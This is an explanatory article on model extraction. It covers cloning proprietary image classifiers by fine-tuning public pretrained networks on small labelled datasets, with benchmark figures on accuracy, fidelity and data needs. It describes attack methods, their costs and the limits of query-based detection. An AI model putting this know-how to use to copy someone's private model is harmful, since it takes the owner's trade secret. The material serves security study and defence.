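# Cloning a vision model by fine-tuning a public pretrained model on a small dataset

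## What is a cloned vision model, and what does the attacker start with?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as a list of bird species, kinds of room, or grades of eye disease. A cloned vision model, or clone, is a classifier that someone trains to do the job of a private one, called the victim model. Security researchers call this "model extraction" or "model stealing", and most of their work concerns attackers who send pictures to the victim and train on its outputs. A simpler method is to download a large, free classifier trained on public photographs, called the source model, and train it further on a small labelled dataset collected for the victim's task.

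Almost all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic operations using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Such a network can be split into two parts. The backbone, which is every layer but the last, turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers called features. The head, which is the last layer, computes one weighted sum of the features for each class, and the softmax function converts those sums into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the predicted label. ResNet-34, a 34-layer network common in these experiments, has about 21 million weights and produces 512 features per image. A head for 200 bird species needs 512 × 200 weights plus 200 offsets, or 102,600 numbers, which is about half a percent of the network's total. The rest are in the backbone, which is the part that carries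 over to other tasks.

Training from scratch starts with random weights. The network predicts label probabilities for a batch of images, a loss function measures how far these are from the correct labels, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Pretraining means doing this on a large general dataset, usually ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Fine-tuning means giving the pretrained network a new head and continuing the training on a smaller dataset for a different job. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the layers, while linear probing trains only the new head and leaves the backbone frozen. The pretraining job is called the source task, and the victim's job, which the clone must learn, is called the target task.

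### Why a trained classifier is worth copying

Building a good classifier costs money. The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) lists the costs of collecting and labelling images (often by human experts), choosing the architecture and training settings, and computing time, usually over many rounds of trial and error. Owners earn this money back by keeping the model on a server and selling its predictions. Each image a customer submits is a query, and in 2018 image-recognition services charged one to two dollars per thousand queries.

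Someone with a clone can stop paying those fees, or open a rival service with lower ones, as Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) describe in *Attackers Can Do Better*. According to Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, current law protects such models as trade secrets, but only while they remain secret.

When the victim's owner also started from a free public model, the private part is mostly the labelled images for the task and the work of tuning on them. An attacker who downloads the same model lacks only this fine-tuning, which is a much smaller step than pretraining. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018), which presented the best-known attack on image classifiers, tested it on four victims of this kind. All were ResNet-34 networks with ImageNet weights, each fine-tuned on between 6,000 and 34,100 images.

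### Accuracy and fidelity

There are two ways to score a clone, and they can disagree. Write C(x) for the label the clone gives to image x, V(x) for the victim's label and y for the correct one. Over N test images,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[C(x_i)=y_i] \qquad\qquad \text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[C(x_i)=V(x_i)]$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is one when the equality holds and zero otherwise. Accuracy compares the clone with the truth. Fidelity, or agreement, compares it with the victim, mistakes included.

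In a hypothetical test of ten images, the victim gets images 1 to 8 right and 9 and 10 wrong. One attacker trained clone A on good labels of their own, and another trained clone B on the victim's answers.

| Test images | Victim | Clone A | Clone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 to 8 | right | right | right |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | right | wrong, same labels as the victim |
| Accuracy | 80% | 90% | 70% |
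| Fidelity to the victim | – | 70% | 90% |

Clone A classifies images more accurately but copies the victim less closely. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had already noted that this can happen in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) sorted attacks by whether they aim for accuracy or fidelity. A thief who wants a working product needs accuracy, which is easier to achieve because the clone doesn't have to reproduce the victim's errors. Someone who wants to prepare other attacks on the victim, for example by finding small changes to an image that fool it, benefits more from fidelity.

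High fidelity can be weak evidence of copying, because accurate classifiers agree whenever both are right. If their accuracies are a and v, both are right on at least a + v − 1 of the images. Two independently trained classifiers that are each 95% accurate therefore have a fidelity of at least 90%. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues measure "joint accuracy", the share of images that victim and clone both get right. It is 70% for both clones in the table. Subtracting it from fidelity gives the share of images on which victim and clone give the same wrong label, which is zero for clone A and 20% for clone B.

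Fidelity also has a practical limit. Jagielski and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, varying only the starting weights and the order of the images. The networks agreed on about 93.4% of the test images, at a test accuracy of about 90%. With both factors fixed, leaving only tiny irregularities in the graphics hardware, agreement rose no higher than 93.7%. At least on this dataset, an attacker using ordinary training would therefore fall well short of a perfect copy, even with the victim's exact training set.

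### Three attackers with the same download

Suppose three attackers all hold the same public source model. What separates them is what else they have.

The data-only attacker has a small set of images with correct labels and never touches the victim. This attacker knows the task and the list of classes, which a product description or a few minutes with the product would reveal. The costs are images, annotation and a training run. Nothing appears in the owner's records, because no contact took place, and nothing of the victim ends up in the clone. Any mistakes the two models share come from hard images, similar data or a common source model. (Whether this is theft at all is a fair question.)

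The querying attacker has unlabeled images and uses the victim's outputs as labels. The victim may return a hard label, which is the top class alone, or a soft label, which is the full list of class probabilities. The images may be in-distribution, meaning the same kind of data as the victim's training set, or proxy data from somewhere else, such as random web photographs sent to a bird classifier. Some attackers generate synthetic images instead of using real ones.

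The cost depends heavily on that choice. A 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues of 47 papers on attacks against image classifiers found that most experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries, while attacks using artificial images usually needed millions. At one to two dollars per thousand, 50,000 queries cost 50 to 100 dollars and a million cost 1,000 to 2,000, so price alone deters few attackers with a commercial motive.

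Queries leave traces because each one passes through the owner's server under some account. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) built a filter that separates the victim's usual kind of image from everything else. It caught up to 99% of the attacker's queries when the attacker used proxy data. The researchers concede that neither their filter nor the other detectors of the time apply when the attacker sends in-distribution images, which look like ordinary customers' queries. The clone may carry a second trace, because training on the victim's answers passes on some of its mistakes.

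The weight-holding attacker has part of the victim model. A company that puts its classifier in a phone app ships the weights on hardware it doesn't control, and may shield only some of the layers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attacks, made without knowledge of the model's internals, from white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of them. This attacker falls between the two, knowing some layers but not others, and still needs labelled images to train the missing part. Instead of paying query fees, the attacker has to do engineering work, which can be considerable. Jagielski and colleagues review an earlier attack in which Batina and colleagues recovered a network's weights by monitoring the power use of the microprocessor that ran it. If the app works offline, the owner's server has no record of the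 attack. But copied layers stay recognisable in the clone unless later training changes them a good deal, so an owner who gets hold of the clone can compare its layers with the original's.

### From solving equations to Knockoff Nets

The survey by Oliynyk and colleagues finds one precursor in 2005 and dates the main body of work from 2016, the year of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues. Its targets were small, and none was a modern vision network. In the simplest case, a logistic regression with two classes, the model computes a weighted sum of the input's d features, adds an offset, and squashes the result into a probability p. Anyone who sees p can undo the squashing:

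$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + \beta$$

This is a linear equation in the unknown weights w and offset β. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries recover the model exactly. Tramèr and colleagues showed that related methods work on commercial services by attacking models they had trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they copied a model for handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

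The approach does not scale to image classifiers of useful size. The same researchers also extracted a small neural network with 2,225 parameters, and the closest match took 11,125 queries, or five per parameter. At that rate, ResNet-34 would need more than 100 million queries, with no guarantee that the solver would find the right answer. When Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) tried the method for the published version of *Knockoff Nets*, the result was no better than chance.

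In between, Papernot and colleagues cloned models for a different purpose. They trained substitute models to craft adversarial examples, which are images with small perturbations that make a classifier fail, and then used those images against the victim. Attacks of this type start from a few seed images and generate more by perturbing them. They aim to trace the boundaries between the victim's classes rather than to replace the victim. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, notes that the resulting clones are much less accurate than clones from other attacks, so their scores are a poor guide to what a thief could achieve.

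*Knockoff Nets* went directly for the job. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's architecture, its training data or even the meaning of its classes. The attack has two steps:

1. Send the victim a large set of unrelated photographs and store the probabilities it returns.
2. Take a network with ImageNet weights and train it until its probabilities on those photographs match the stored ones.

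With 60,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs as queries, the clone of a general object classifier reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with the victim's 78.8%. The figures were 68.0% and 76.5% for bird species, 66.5% and 74.9% for indoor scenes, and 47.7% and 58.1% for grades of diabetic eye disease. The bird result is striking because more than 90% of the species were absent from the clone's training pictures. Orekondy and colleagues also spent about $30 on queries to clone a commercial service for facial attributes, and their clones achieved 76 to 82% of its performance.

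Atli and colleagues repeated the main experiments with their own victims. Their clones scored close to the victims on objects (72.2% against 74.6%) and birds (70.9% against 77.2%), but the eye-disease clone fell far short, at 53.5% against 71.1%. The attack works, but its success varies a lot with the task.

These numbers don't separate the victim's contribution from the public model's. The clone's starting weights were trained on ImageNet, the query images came from it, and the victims had also started from ImageNet weights. A clone's 68% on birds reflects both a good public backbone and 60,000 outputs from the victim. Measuring how much each contributed requires a comparison with a clone that has the same backbone but no access to the victim.

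*Knockoff Nets* remains a standard attack, and *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two attacks. Its use of ImageNet weights as a starting point also spread, though not to every attack. Oliynyk and colleagues call this common practice for image classification, but only 18 of the 47 papers in their review report how the clone's training began. Nine of those started from scratch, seven started from pretrained weights, and two tried both. The accuracy figures in the other 29 are hard to compare because a pretrained start can be a large advantage.

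### The benchmarks

The experiments repeatedly use ten public image datasets. Overlap with ImageNet affects how to interpret the results, because it helps a clone that starts from ImageNet weights regardless of the victim. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain ImageNet images, and 42% of Caltech-256's categories are also ImageNet categories, compared with 15% for Indoor-67 and 1% for CUB-200.

| Benchmark | What it contains |
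|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories; the usual source task |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes |
| CIFAR-100 | the same size and format as CIFAR-10, with 100 finer classes |
| SVHN | house-number digits from street photographs: 73,257 training and 26,032 test images, 10 classes |
| STL-10 | 10 classes at 96 × 96 pixels, with only 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones |
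| CINIC-10 | 270,000 images in the CIFAR-10 classes, from CIFAR-10 and shrunken ImageNet pictures; often the proxy data for CIFAR-10 victims |
| Caltech-256 | about 30,000 photographs of everyday objects in 256 categories |
| CUB-200 | 200 bird species, with 5,994 training and 5,794 test images |
| Indoor-67 | about 15,600 photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene |
| UTKFace | more than 20,000 face photographs with labels for age, gender and ethnicity |

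## How does fine-tuning turn a public model into a clone?

Fine-tuning a clone takes a few dozen lines of code, and the procedure is the same one that companies use for legitimate products. Chilamkurthy's *Transfer Learning for Computer Vision Tutorial* (2017) is the official walkthrough for PyTorch, a free software library for neural networks. It turns ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-34, into a classifier of ants and bees with about 240 training images:

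1. Download the network with its ImageNet weights and delete the head.
2. Attach a new head with one output per target class (here two) and random weights.
3. Resize and normalise the images so that their pixel values match those of the pretraining images. Crop and mirror the training images at random, so that each pass uses slightly different versions.
4. Train for 25 epochs, or passes through the dataset. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, starts at 0.001 and drops by a factor of ten every seven epochs.
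5. After each epoch, score the network on about 150 held-out validation images, and keep the version with the best score.

The attacker has to choose the learning rate and the number of epochs, which are not learned in training. Attackers usually try several values and compare validation scores. Pretrained networks tend to need a small learning rate. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) reports that an ImageNet model fine-tuned on chest X-rays failed to converge at a learning rate of 0.1.

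### The objective

Write θ for the backbone's weights, f_θ(x) for the features it computes from image x, and W and b for the weights and offsets of the head. The predicted probabilities are p(x) = softmax(W f_θ(x) + b). For n labelled images, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L(W,b,\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

where p with the subscript y_i is the probability given to the correct label of image i. An image adds nothing to the sum if that probability is one, 0.69 if it is a half and 4.6 if it is one percent, so confident mistakes cost the most. With θ₀ for the downloaded weights, the two basic methods are

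$$\text{Linear probing:}\quad \min_{W,b}\; L(W,b,\theta_0)$$

$$\text{Full fine-tuning:}\quad \min_{W,b,\theta}\; L(W,b,\theta), \quad \text{starting from } \theta=\theta_0$$

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) points out that full fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in their starting weights. When a network has far more weights than training images, many settings of those weights give a low training loss, but most of them work badly on new images. The starting weights largely determine which setting training reaches.

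Full fine-tuning can damage the backbone's good features at the start. The correction to each backbone weight depends on the head, and the new head is random, so the first updates push those features in arbitrary directions. Kumar and colleagues proved that this distorts the backbone in a simplified two-layer network. Features change for inputs like the training images but not for others, and the head adapts only to the changed features. To reduce the distortion, they train the head alone first, then all layers. Over ten benchmarks, this beat ordinary full fine-tuning by about one percentage point on images like the training set and by ten points on images from a different distribution. The ten-point gain matters to an attacker whose photographs don't come from the victim's customers.

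### Eleven million weights and 1,000 images

PyTorch's *resnet18* page lists 11,689,512 weights. The ImageNet head accounts for 512 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 513,000 of them, which leaves 11,176,512 in the backbone. A new head for ten classes has 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 weights. With 1,000 labelled images, linear probing trains about five weights per image, and full fine-tuning trains about 11,200.

The labels contain very little information by comparison. Each label identifies one of ten classes, so it carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and all 1,000 together hold about 3,300 bits. That is less than one bit per weight of the head and almost none per weight of the backbone. This is too little to train a network's visual features from scratch. Fine-tuning on the attacker's labels can only match distinctions the network already makes to class names, and perhaps adjust those distinctions a little.

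In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) fine-tuned a public face-recognition model to identify 65 people, using ten pictures of each, and it reached 93.47% accuracy. The same network with random starting weights did barely better than guessing, which would give 1.5%. The task strongly favoured fine-tuning, because the public model had already trained on 2.6 million pictures of other people's faces.

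### Why so little data can suffice

The usual explanation is feature reuse. Early layers of an image network respond to simple patterns such as edges, later layers respond to more complex shapes, and many tasks need the same patterns. Neyshabur and colleagues compared networks started from pretrained weights with networks started from random weights on photographs, clip art, quick hand drawings and chest X-rays. Pretraining helped on all four, and it helped most on the photographs, which look most like the ImageNet images used for pretraining.

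A head can then learn from a handful of examples because of how the features are arranged. ResNet-18 turns each image into a point in a 512-dimensional space. Late in the training of a classifier, the points of each class move closer to their centre while the centres of different classes stay far apart, an effect called neural collapse. If the classes of a new task also form tight, separate clusters, a few labelled images are enough to locate each centre, and the classifier can assign new images to the nearest one.

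Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, made this precise. Let s₁² and s₂² be the average squared distances of two classes' points from their centres, and d the distance between the centres. The relevant ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2d^2}$$

With n labelled images per class, the nearest-centre rule has an expected error of at most 16ρ(1 + 1/n) on two classes. If ρ is 0.01, this limit is 17.6% with ten images per class and 16.2% with a hundred. If the clusters are also spherical, the limit for ResNet-18 becomes 16ρ(1/512 + 1/n), which is 1.6% with ten images per class and 0.2% with a hundred.

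Galanti and colleagues also showed that a model forms tight clusters for new classes, provided that it has trained on enough source classes and that the old and new classes come from the same distribution. In their experiments, increasing the number of source classes from 5 to 60 gave tighter clusters on the new task and better accuracy from five images per class. The second condition is plausible if the victim model recognises birds, but doubtful if it classifies X-rays.

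In *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how tightly public ImageNet models cluster the images of a new task before any fine-tuning. They then trained a head on the frozen features. Tighter clusters correlated with higher accuracy across several architectures and datasets, and across the layers of a single network. How tightly a model clustered its pretraining data did not reliably predict its accuracy on the new task.

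The large gap between the general and the spherical limits comes from direction. An image is misclassified only if its point lies more than halfway towards the wrong centre, so only the spread along the line between the centres matters. Write σ² for the variance along that line. By a standard inequality, the chance of straying more than d/2 in one direction is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(d/2)^2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

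*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) builds its error bound on this term. The paper studies models that learn from images without labels, a common type of public backbone today. As the models trained, σ²/d² fell from between ½ and 2 to between 1/32 and 1/8, while the total spread shrank only modestly. The remaining terms in the bound come from misplacing the centres. These terms shrink as n grows, so more labels reduce that part of the error, but the rest depends on the backbone. With downloaded models, the bound followed the measured error closely, although the test classes came from a subset of ImageNet and several of the models had been pretrained on ImageNet.

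### What the weights contribute besides features

Some of the advantage of pretrained weights must come from something cruder than features, such as weights of a suitable size. Neyshabur and colleagues cut the target images into square blocks, some as small as a single pixel, and shuffled the blocks. This destroys shapes and textures but keeps the overall distribution of pixel values. The accuracy advantage of pretrained weights shrank as the blocks got smaller on photographs and clip art, as feature reuse would predict, but not on hand drawings. Pretrained networks also kept learning quickly on shuffled images, while networks that started from random weights slowed down drastically.

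In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022), Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing three kinds of starting weights: ordinary random weights, random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer as an ImageNet model ("statistics"), and the ImageNet weights themselves. They tested several architectures, including ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer with fewer built-in assumptions about images. Higher scores are better, but each dataset has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

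| Dataset | Images | ResNet-50: random / statistics / ImageNet | DeiT-S: random / statistics / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-disease grades | 3,662 | 0.845 / 0.848 / 0.888 | 0.684 / 0.721 / 0.894 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 0.919 / 0.933 / 0.957 | 0.907 / 0.895 / 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | about 25,300 | 0.664 / 0.635 / 0.795 | 0.576 / 0.607 / 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 0.796 / 0.794 / 0.800 | 0.740 / 0.734 / 0.792 |
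| Lymph-node tissue | 327,680 | 0.948 / 0.959 / 0.960 | 0.921 / 0.916 / 0.962 |

On the two largest datasets, the ImageNet weights give ResNet-50 almost no benefit beyond that of their statistics. Earlier researchers studied similar cases and concluded that feature reuse matters little. On the three smaller datasets, the weights themselves clearly help, and DeiT-S depends on them on every dataset. Feature reuse matters most when the dataset is small, as it is for an attacker with a few thousand images or fewer.

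Pretrained weights also determine roughly what final weights the clone has. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned the same ImageNet model twice on photographs. The distance between the two sets of final weights was 193, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. When they averaged the weights of the two fine-tuned models in various proportions, every mixture worked about as well as the originals, whereas mixtures of the two from-scratch networks performed much worse. The fine-tuned models also made similar mistakes. A victim and clone that start from the same public model can therefore make the same errors even if the cloner never queried the victim, so shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying.

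### How a small dataset misleads the attacker

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that don't recur in new ones. Even a linear probe can do this. With 512 features, a linear rule can reproduce any two-class labelling of up to 513 images, including a random one, unless their features happen to fall in a special arrangement. Perfect training accuracy on 500 images is therefore no evidence that the clone works on new ones. Full fine-tuning has much more capacity to overfit, and Li and colleagues found less overfitting on scarce data when they trained under a tenth of the weights. The common precaution is early stopping, which ends training when the validation score stops improving.

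That score is itself unreliable when the validation set is small. In Chilamkurthy's full fine-tuning run, validation accuracy moved between 88.2% and 96.1% over the 25 epochs, and ended at 92.2%. Much of this may be chance. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 94%, the standard error on 150 images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{150}} \approx 1.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

Keeping the best of 25 epochs favours lucky ones, so the winning score is probably too high. Comparisons between methods are just as unreliable. Linear probing peaked at 94.8% in the same tutorial, 1.3 points below full fine-tuning, a difference of two images. Both scores also overstate how well the method works, because the ant and bee images come from ImageNet. An unbiased estimate needs a separate test set that wasn't used to make any choices, which leaves fewer labelled images for training.

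Class imbalance adds a bias that overall accuracy can hide. If 90% of the test images show healthy eyes, a clone that always answers "healthy" scores 90%. Rare classes also suffer in training, because the estimated centre of class i misses the true one by an average squared distance of s_i²/n_i. Luthra and colleagues calculate how much closer a new image is to its own class's estimated centre than to another's, assuming equal numbers of training images. With unequal numbers, the same calculation gives an expected difference in squared distance of

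$$d^2 + \frac{s_j^2}{n_j} - \frac{s_i^2}{n_i}$$

for an image of class i compared with class j. Suppose both spreads equal d², and the attacker has 100 images of a common disease and five of a rare one. The safety margin is then 1.19 d² for the common disease and only 0.81 d² for the rare one, although the backbone separates both equally well. Attackers can collect more images of the rare class or give it more weight in the loss, but heavier weighting does not add any new examples.

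### What a run costs

The ants-and-bees run took 35 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), and Chilamkurthy estimates 15 to 25 minutes on an ordinary processor (CPU). *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of wildlife cameras in the UK, gives current figures for larger backbones. One full run with DINOv2, a public model pretrained without labels, took 44 minutes and used 3.8 GB of graphics memory and 0.19 kWh of electricity. Six runs with its successor, DINOv3, took 6.8 GPU-hours and 1.52 kWh in total, or about 1.1 GPU-hours and 0.25 kWh each.

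Pretraining the largest DINOv3 model, with seven billion weights, took 61,440 GPU-hours and 47 MWh, according to *DINOv3* (2025). That is roughly 185,000 times the electricity of one of the fine-tuning runs. The ratio is rough because the hardware and possibly the model sizes differ, and it excludes the rest of the DINOv3 project, which used about nine million GPU-hours. Someone who downloads the weights pays for none of this. Even a hundred trial runs would use only about 25 kWh at DINOv3's rate of electricity use, so the attacker's main expense is likely to be the labelled images.

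## How much labelled data does a clone need?

Labelled images are the attacker's main expense, so the useful measurement is how accuracy rises with their number. Accuracy on everyday objects is high even with few images. A clone that starts from ImageNet weights classifies about 80% of CIFAR-10 correctly after training on 1,000 images, and the best public backbones now come close to their final accuracy with a few images per class. On other tasks, such as estimating the camera's angle to an object, strong backbones still get more than half the answers wrong after 1,000 images.

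### From 1,000 to 45,000 images on CIFAR-10

The most systematic measurements come from *Attackers Can Do Better*, in which Oliynyk and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers. One was SimpleNet, a small network with about five million weights, trained from scratch to 91.76% accuracy. The other two were ResNet-34s, one trained from scratch (93.61%) and one fine-tuned from ImageNet weights (97.14%). All three returned only hard labels.

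The researchers trained 180 clones of each victim, covering three architectures, three sources of images, five budgets and four ways of choosing the images. The SimpleNet clones started from random weights, and the ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 clones started from ImageNet weights. The table gives the percentage accuracy of clones of the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch, when the attacker chose images at random. All test images came from CIFAR-10.

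| Attacker's images | Clone | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimpleNet, from scratch | 50.4 | 72.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, pretrained | 82.3 | 89.1 | 92.0 | 93.4 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 79.4 | 88.5 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| CINIC-10 | SimpleNet, from scratch | 41.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 | 78.4 | 84.4 |
| CINIC-10 | ResNet-18, pretrained | 71.3 | 82.2 | 84.8 | 87.3 | 89.4 |
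| CINIC-10 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 73.5 | 81.9 | 86.0 | 89.1 | 90.2 |
| Generated | SimpleNet, from scratch | 24.4 | 37.5 | 43.0 | 54.3 | 67.6 |
| Generated | ResNet-18, pretrained | 66.1 | 69.4 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 77.1 |
| Generated | ResNet-34, pretrained | 65.7 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 77.2 |

With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the pretrained ResNet-18 reached about 82% accuracy and SimpleNet about 50%. SimpleNet needed between 10,000 and 20,000 images to reach 82%. The two clones differ in architecture as well as starting weights, so this doesn't show that pretraining alone reduces the data needed by a factor of ten or more. SimpleNet may be a weaker network for this task, since it also had the lowest accuracy of the three victim models.

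The choice of victim hardly affects these scores. A ResNet-18 clone trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images scored between 82.2% and 82.6%, whichever of the three victims it cloned. This is probably because the victims label most such images correctly, so their hard labels are close to those of a careful annotator. The CIFAR-10 rows are therefore a reasonable estimate for a data-only attacker too. A clone can also score higher than its victim. The pretrained ResNet-34 clone outscored the SimpleNet victim with 10,000 images (92.6% against 91.8%) and the from-scratch ResNet-34 victim with 20,000. No clone outscored the pretrained victim, although the best came within a percentage point of it.

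The budgets count only training images. Each attacker also used 5,000 validation images, five times the smallest budget, to choose the training settings. An attacker with only 1,000 labelled images in total would need to set some aside for validation and would choose settings less reliably, so 82% is somewhat optimistic.

Among the pretrained clones, ResNet-18 did better with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and ResNet-34 did better with 45,000. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose a clone size that suits the amount and difficulty of their data, and worry less about matching the victim's architecture. This helps attackers, who usually don't know that architecture.

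### The same network with and without pretraining

Ahamed, Roy and colleagues (2025) test pretraining more cleanly in *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*. Most of the victim models came from federated learning, in which several organisations train on their own data without sharing raw images, and a server averages the resulting weights. Such a model looks like any other classifier to an attacker who only sends queries.

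The researchers trained each victim on half of a dataset's training images and drew the attacker's queries from the other half. They trained a ResNet clone on the victim's answers, once from random weights and once from pretrained weights, using the same number of queries each time. The next table shows their accuracy figures averaged over three ResNet victims: one trained in the ordinary way, one trained by five participants and one trained by ten.

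| Queries | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, pretrained | FashionMNIST, from scratch | FashionMNIST, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 52.4% | 66.0% | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| 10,000 | 58.9% | 70.3% | 87.1% | 88.8% |
| 20,000 | 65.7% | 73.7% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| 25,000 | 68.6% | 75.8% | 89.4% | 90.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the pretrained clone did as well with 5,000 images as the from-scratch clone did with 20,000, so pretraining cut the data needed by a factor of four. The pretrained clone's lead shrank from nearly 14 percentage points at 5,000 images to about seven at 25,000. On FashionMNIST, its lead was three points at most, because the task is easy enough that a network trained from scratch gets 85% right with 5,000 examples.

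With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ahamed and colleagues' pretrained clones average 66%, much lower than the 89% or so that Oliynyk and colleagues' clones reached. The cause is unclear because Ahamed and colleagues don't name their pretraining dataset or the depth of their ResNet. Since results can differ by about 23 points on the same benchmark with the same number of images, a single figure is not a reliable guide to how much data a clone needs. The comparison between the two starting points is more reliable because it holds the rest constant.

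Ahamed and colleagues also write that their best CIFAR-10 clone, at 76.12% accuracy, nearly matched its victim, at 76.52%. But their results table lists the victim's accuracy as 82.39%, which makes the gap about six points.

### Photographs from elsewhere, and generated ones

An attacker who can't get images like the victim's may need several times as many. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, a pretrained ResNet-18 needed 5,000 CINIC-10 images to match the accuracy it reached with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The gap widened at higher accuracy, where 45,000 CINIC-10 images did about as well as 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Because CINIC-10 partly overlaps with CIFAR-10, the gap could be larger for images from an unrelated source.

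The researchers made the generated images with Stable Diffusion, a public model that turns text into pictures. They gave it short prompts such as "ostrich photo" and a list of flaws to avoid, then used the victim model to label the results. ResNet-18 reached 66.1% accuracy with 1,000 generated images and 77.1% with 45,000, which was still lower than with 1,000 real images. Adding more generated images didn't always help. Against the pretrained victim, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 72.0% with 5,000 images to 69.0% with 20,000.

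Generated images are still attractive because they cost almost nothing and their prompts already name a class. The from-scratch ResNet-34 victim assigned 91.4% of the generated validation images to the class named in the prompt. A data-only attacker who used the prompts as labels would therefore have had mostly the same labels and might have reached similar accuracy without any queries, although the study did not test this.

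Attackers with unusual images also misjudge their own clones. With 1,000 generated images, ResNet-18 scored 94.6% on the attacker's generated validation set but 66.1% on real CIFAR-10 pictures. With 45,000 CINIC-10 images, the clone scored 71.0% on the attacker's validation set but 89.4% on CIFAR-10, so the attacker would have underestimated it. If a validation set doesn't resemble the images the clone will be used on, the score may depend more on how difficult the set is than on how good the clone is.

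Choosing images well somewhat reduces the number of labels needed. In active learning, the attacker trains a first clone on a small random set, requests labels for the images it classifies with the least confidence, and trains again. Oliynyk and colleagues picked images near the clone's decision boundaries and kept a varied subset. With 10,000 generated images, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 73.7% to 78.5%. With 1,000 or 5,000, the effect was mixed, probably because the first clone was too inaccurate to be a good guide to which images were informative. With 1,000 real CIFAR-10 images, the best of their methods raised the score from 82.3% to 84.5%. A data-only attacker can use the same approach to decide which photographs to send to an annotator.

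### Why fidelity stops near the victim's accuracy

Some clones became more accurate than their victims, but Oliynyk and colleagues noticed that the clones' fidelity levelled off close to the victim's accuracy. When the attacker had 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and used the victim's architecture, clones of victims with accuracies of 91.8%, 93.6% and 97.1% reached fidelities of 90.6%, 93.5% and 96.8%, respectively.

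To find out why, they separated the victim's correct answers from its mistakes. Write V for the victim's accuracy, F for the clone's fidelity and J for their joint accuracy, so that F − J is the share of images with the same wrong label. This gives two rates:

$$\text{correct answers copied} = \frac{J}{V} \qquad\qquad \text{mistakes copied} = \frac{F-J}{1-V}$$

For the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch and its ResNet-34 clone, V is 93.61%, J is 92.15% and F is 93.50%. The clone copied 98.4% of the victim's correct answers (92.15/93.61) but only 21.1% of its mistakes (1.35/6.39). The clone's accuracy, A, is 96.67%, so it corrected (A − J)/(1 − V) = 4.52/6.39 = 70.7% of the victim's mistakes. On the remaining 8% of those mistakes, the two models gave different wrong answers.

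| Victim | Clone | Correct answers copied | Mistakes copied | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | SimpleNet, from scratch | 94.8% | 43.6% | 39.4% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | ResNet-34, pretrained | 98.4% | 21.1% | 70.7% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | ResNet-34, pretrained | 98.2% | 51.4% | 39.2% |

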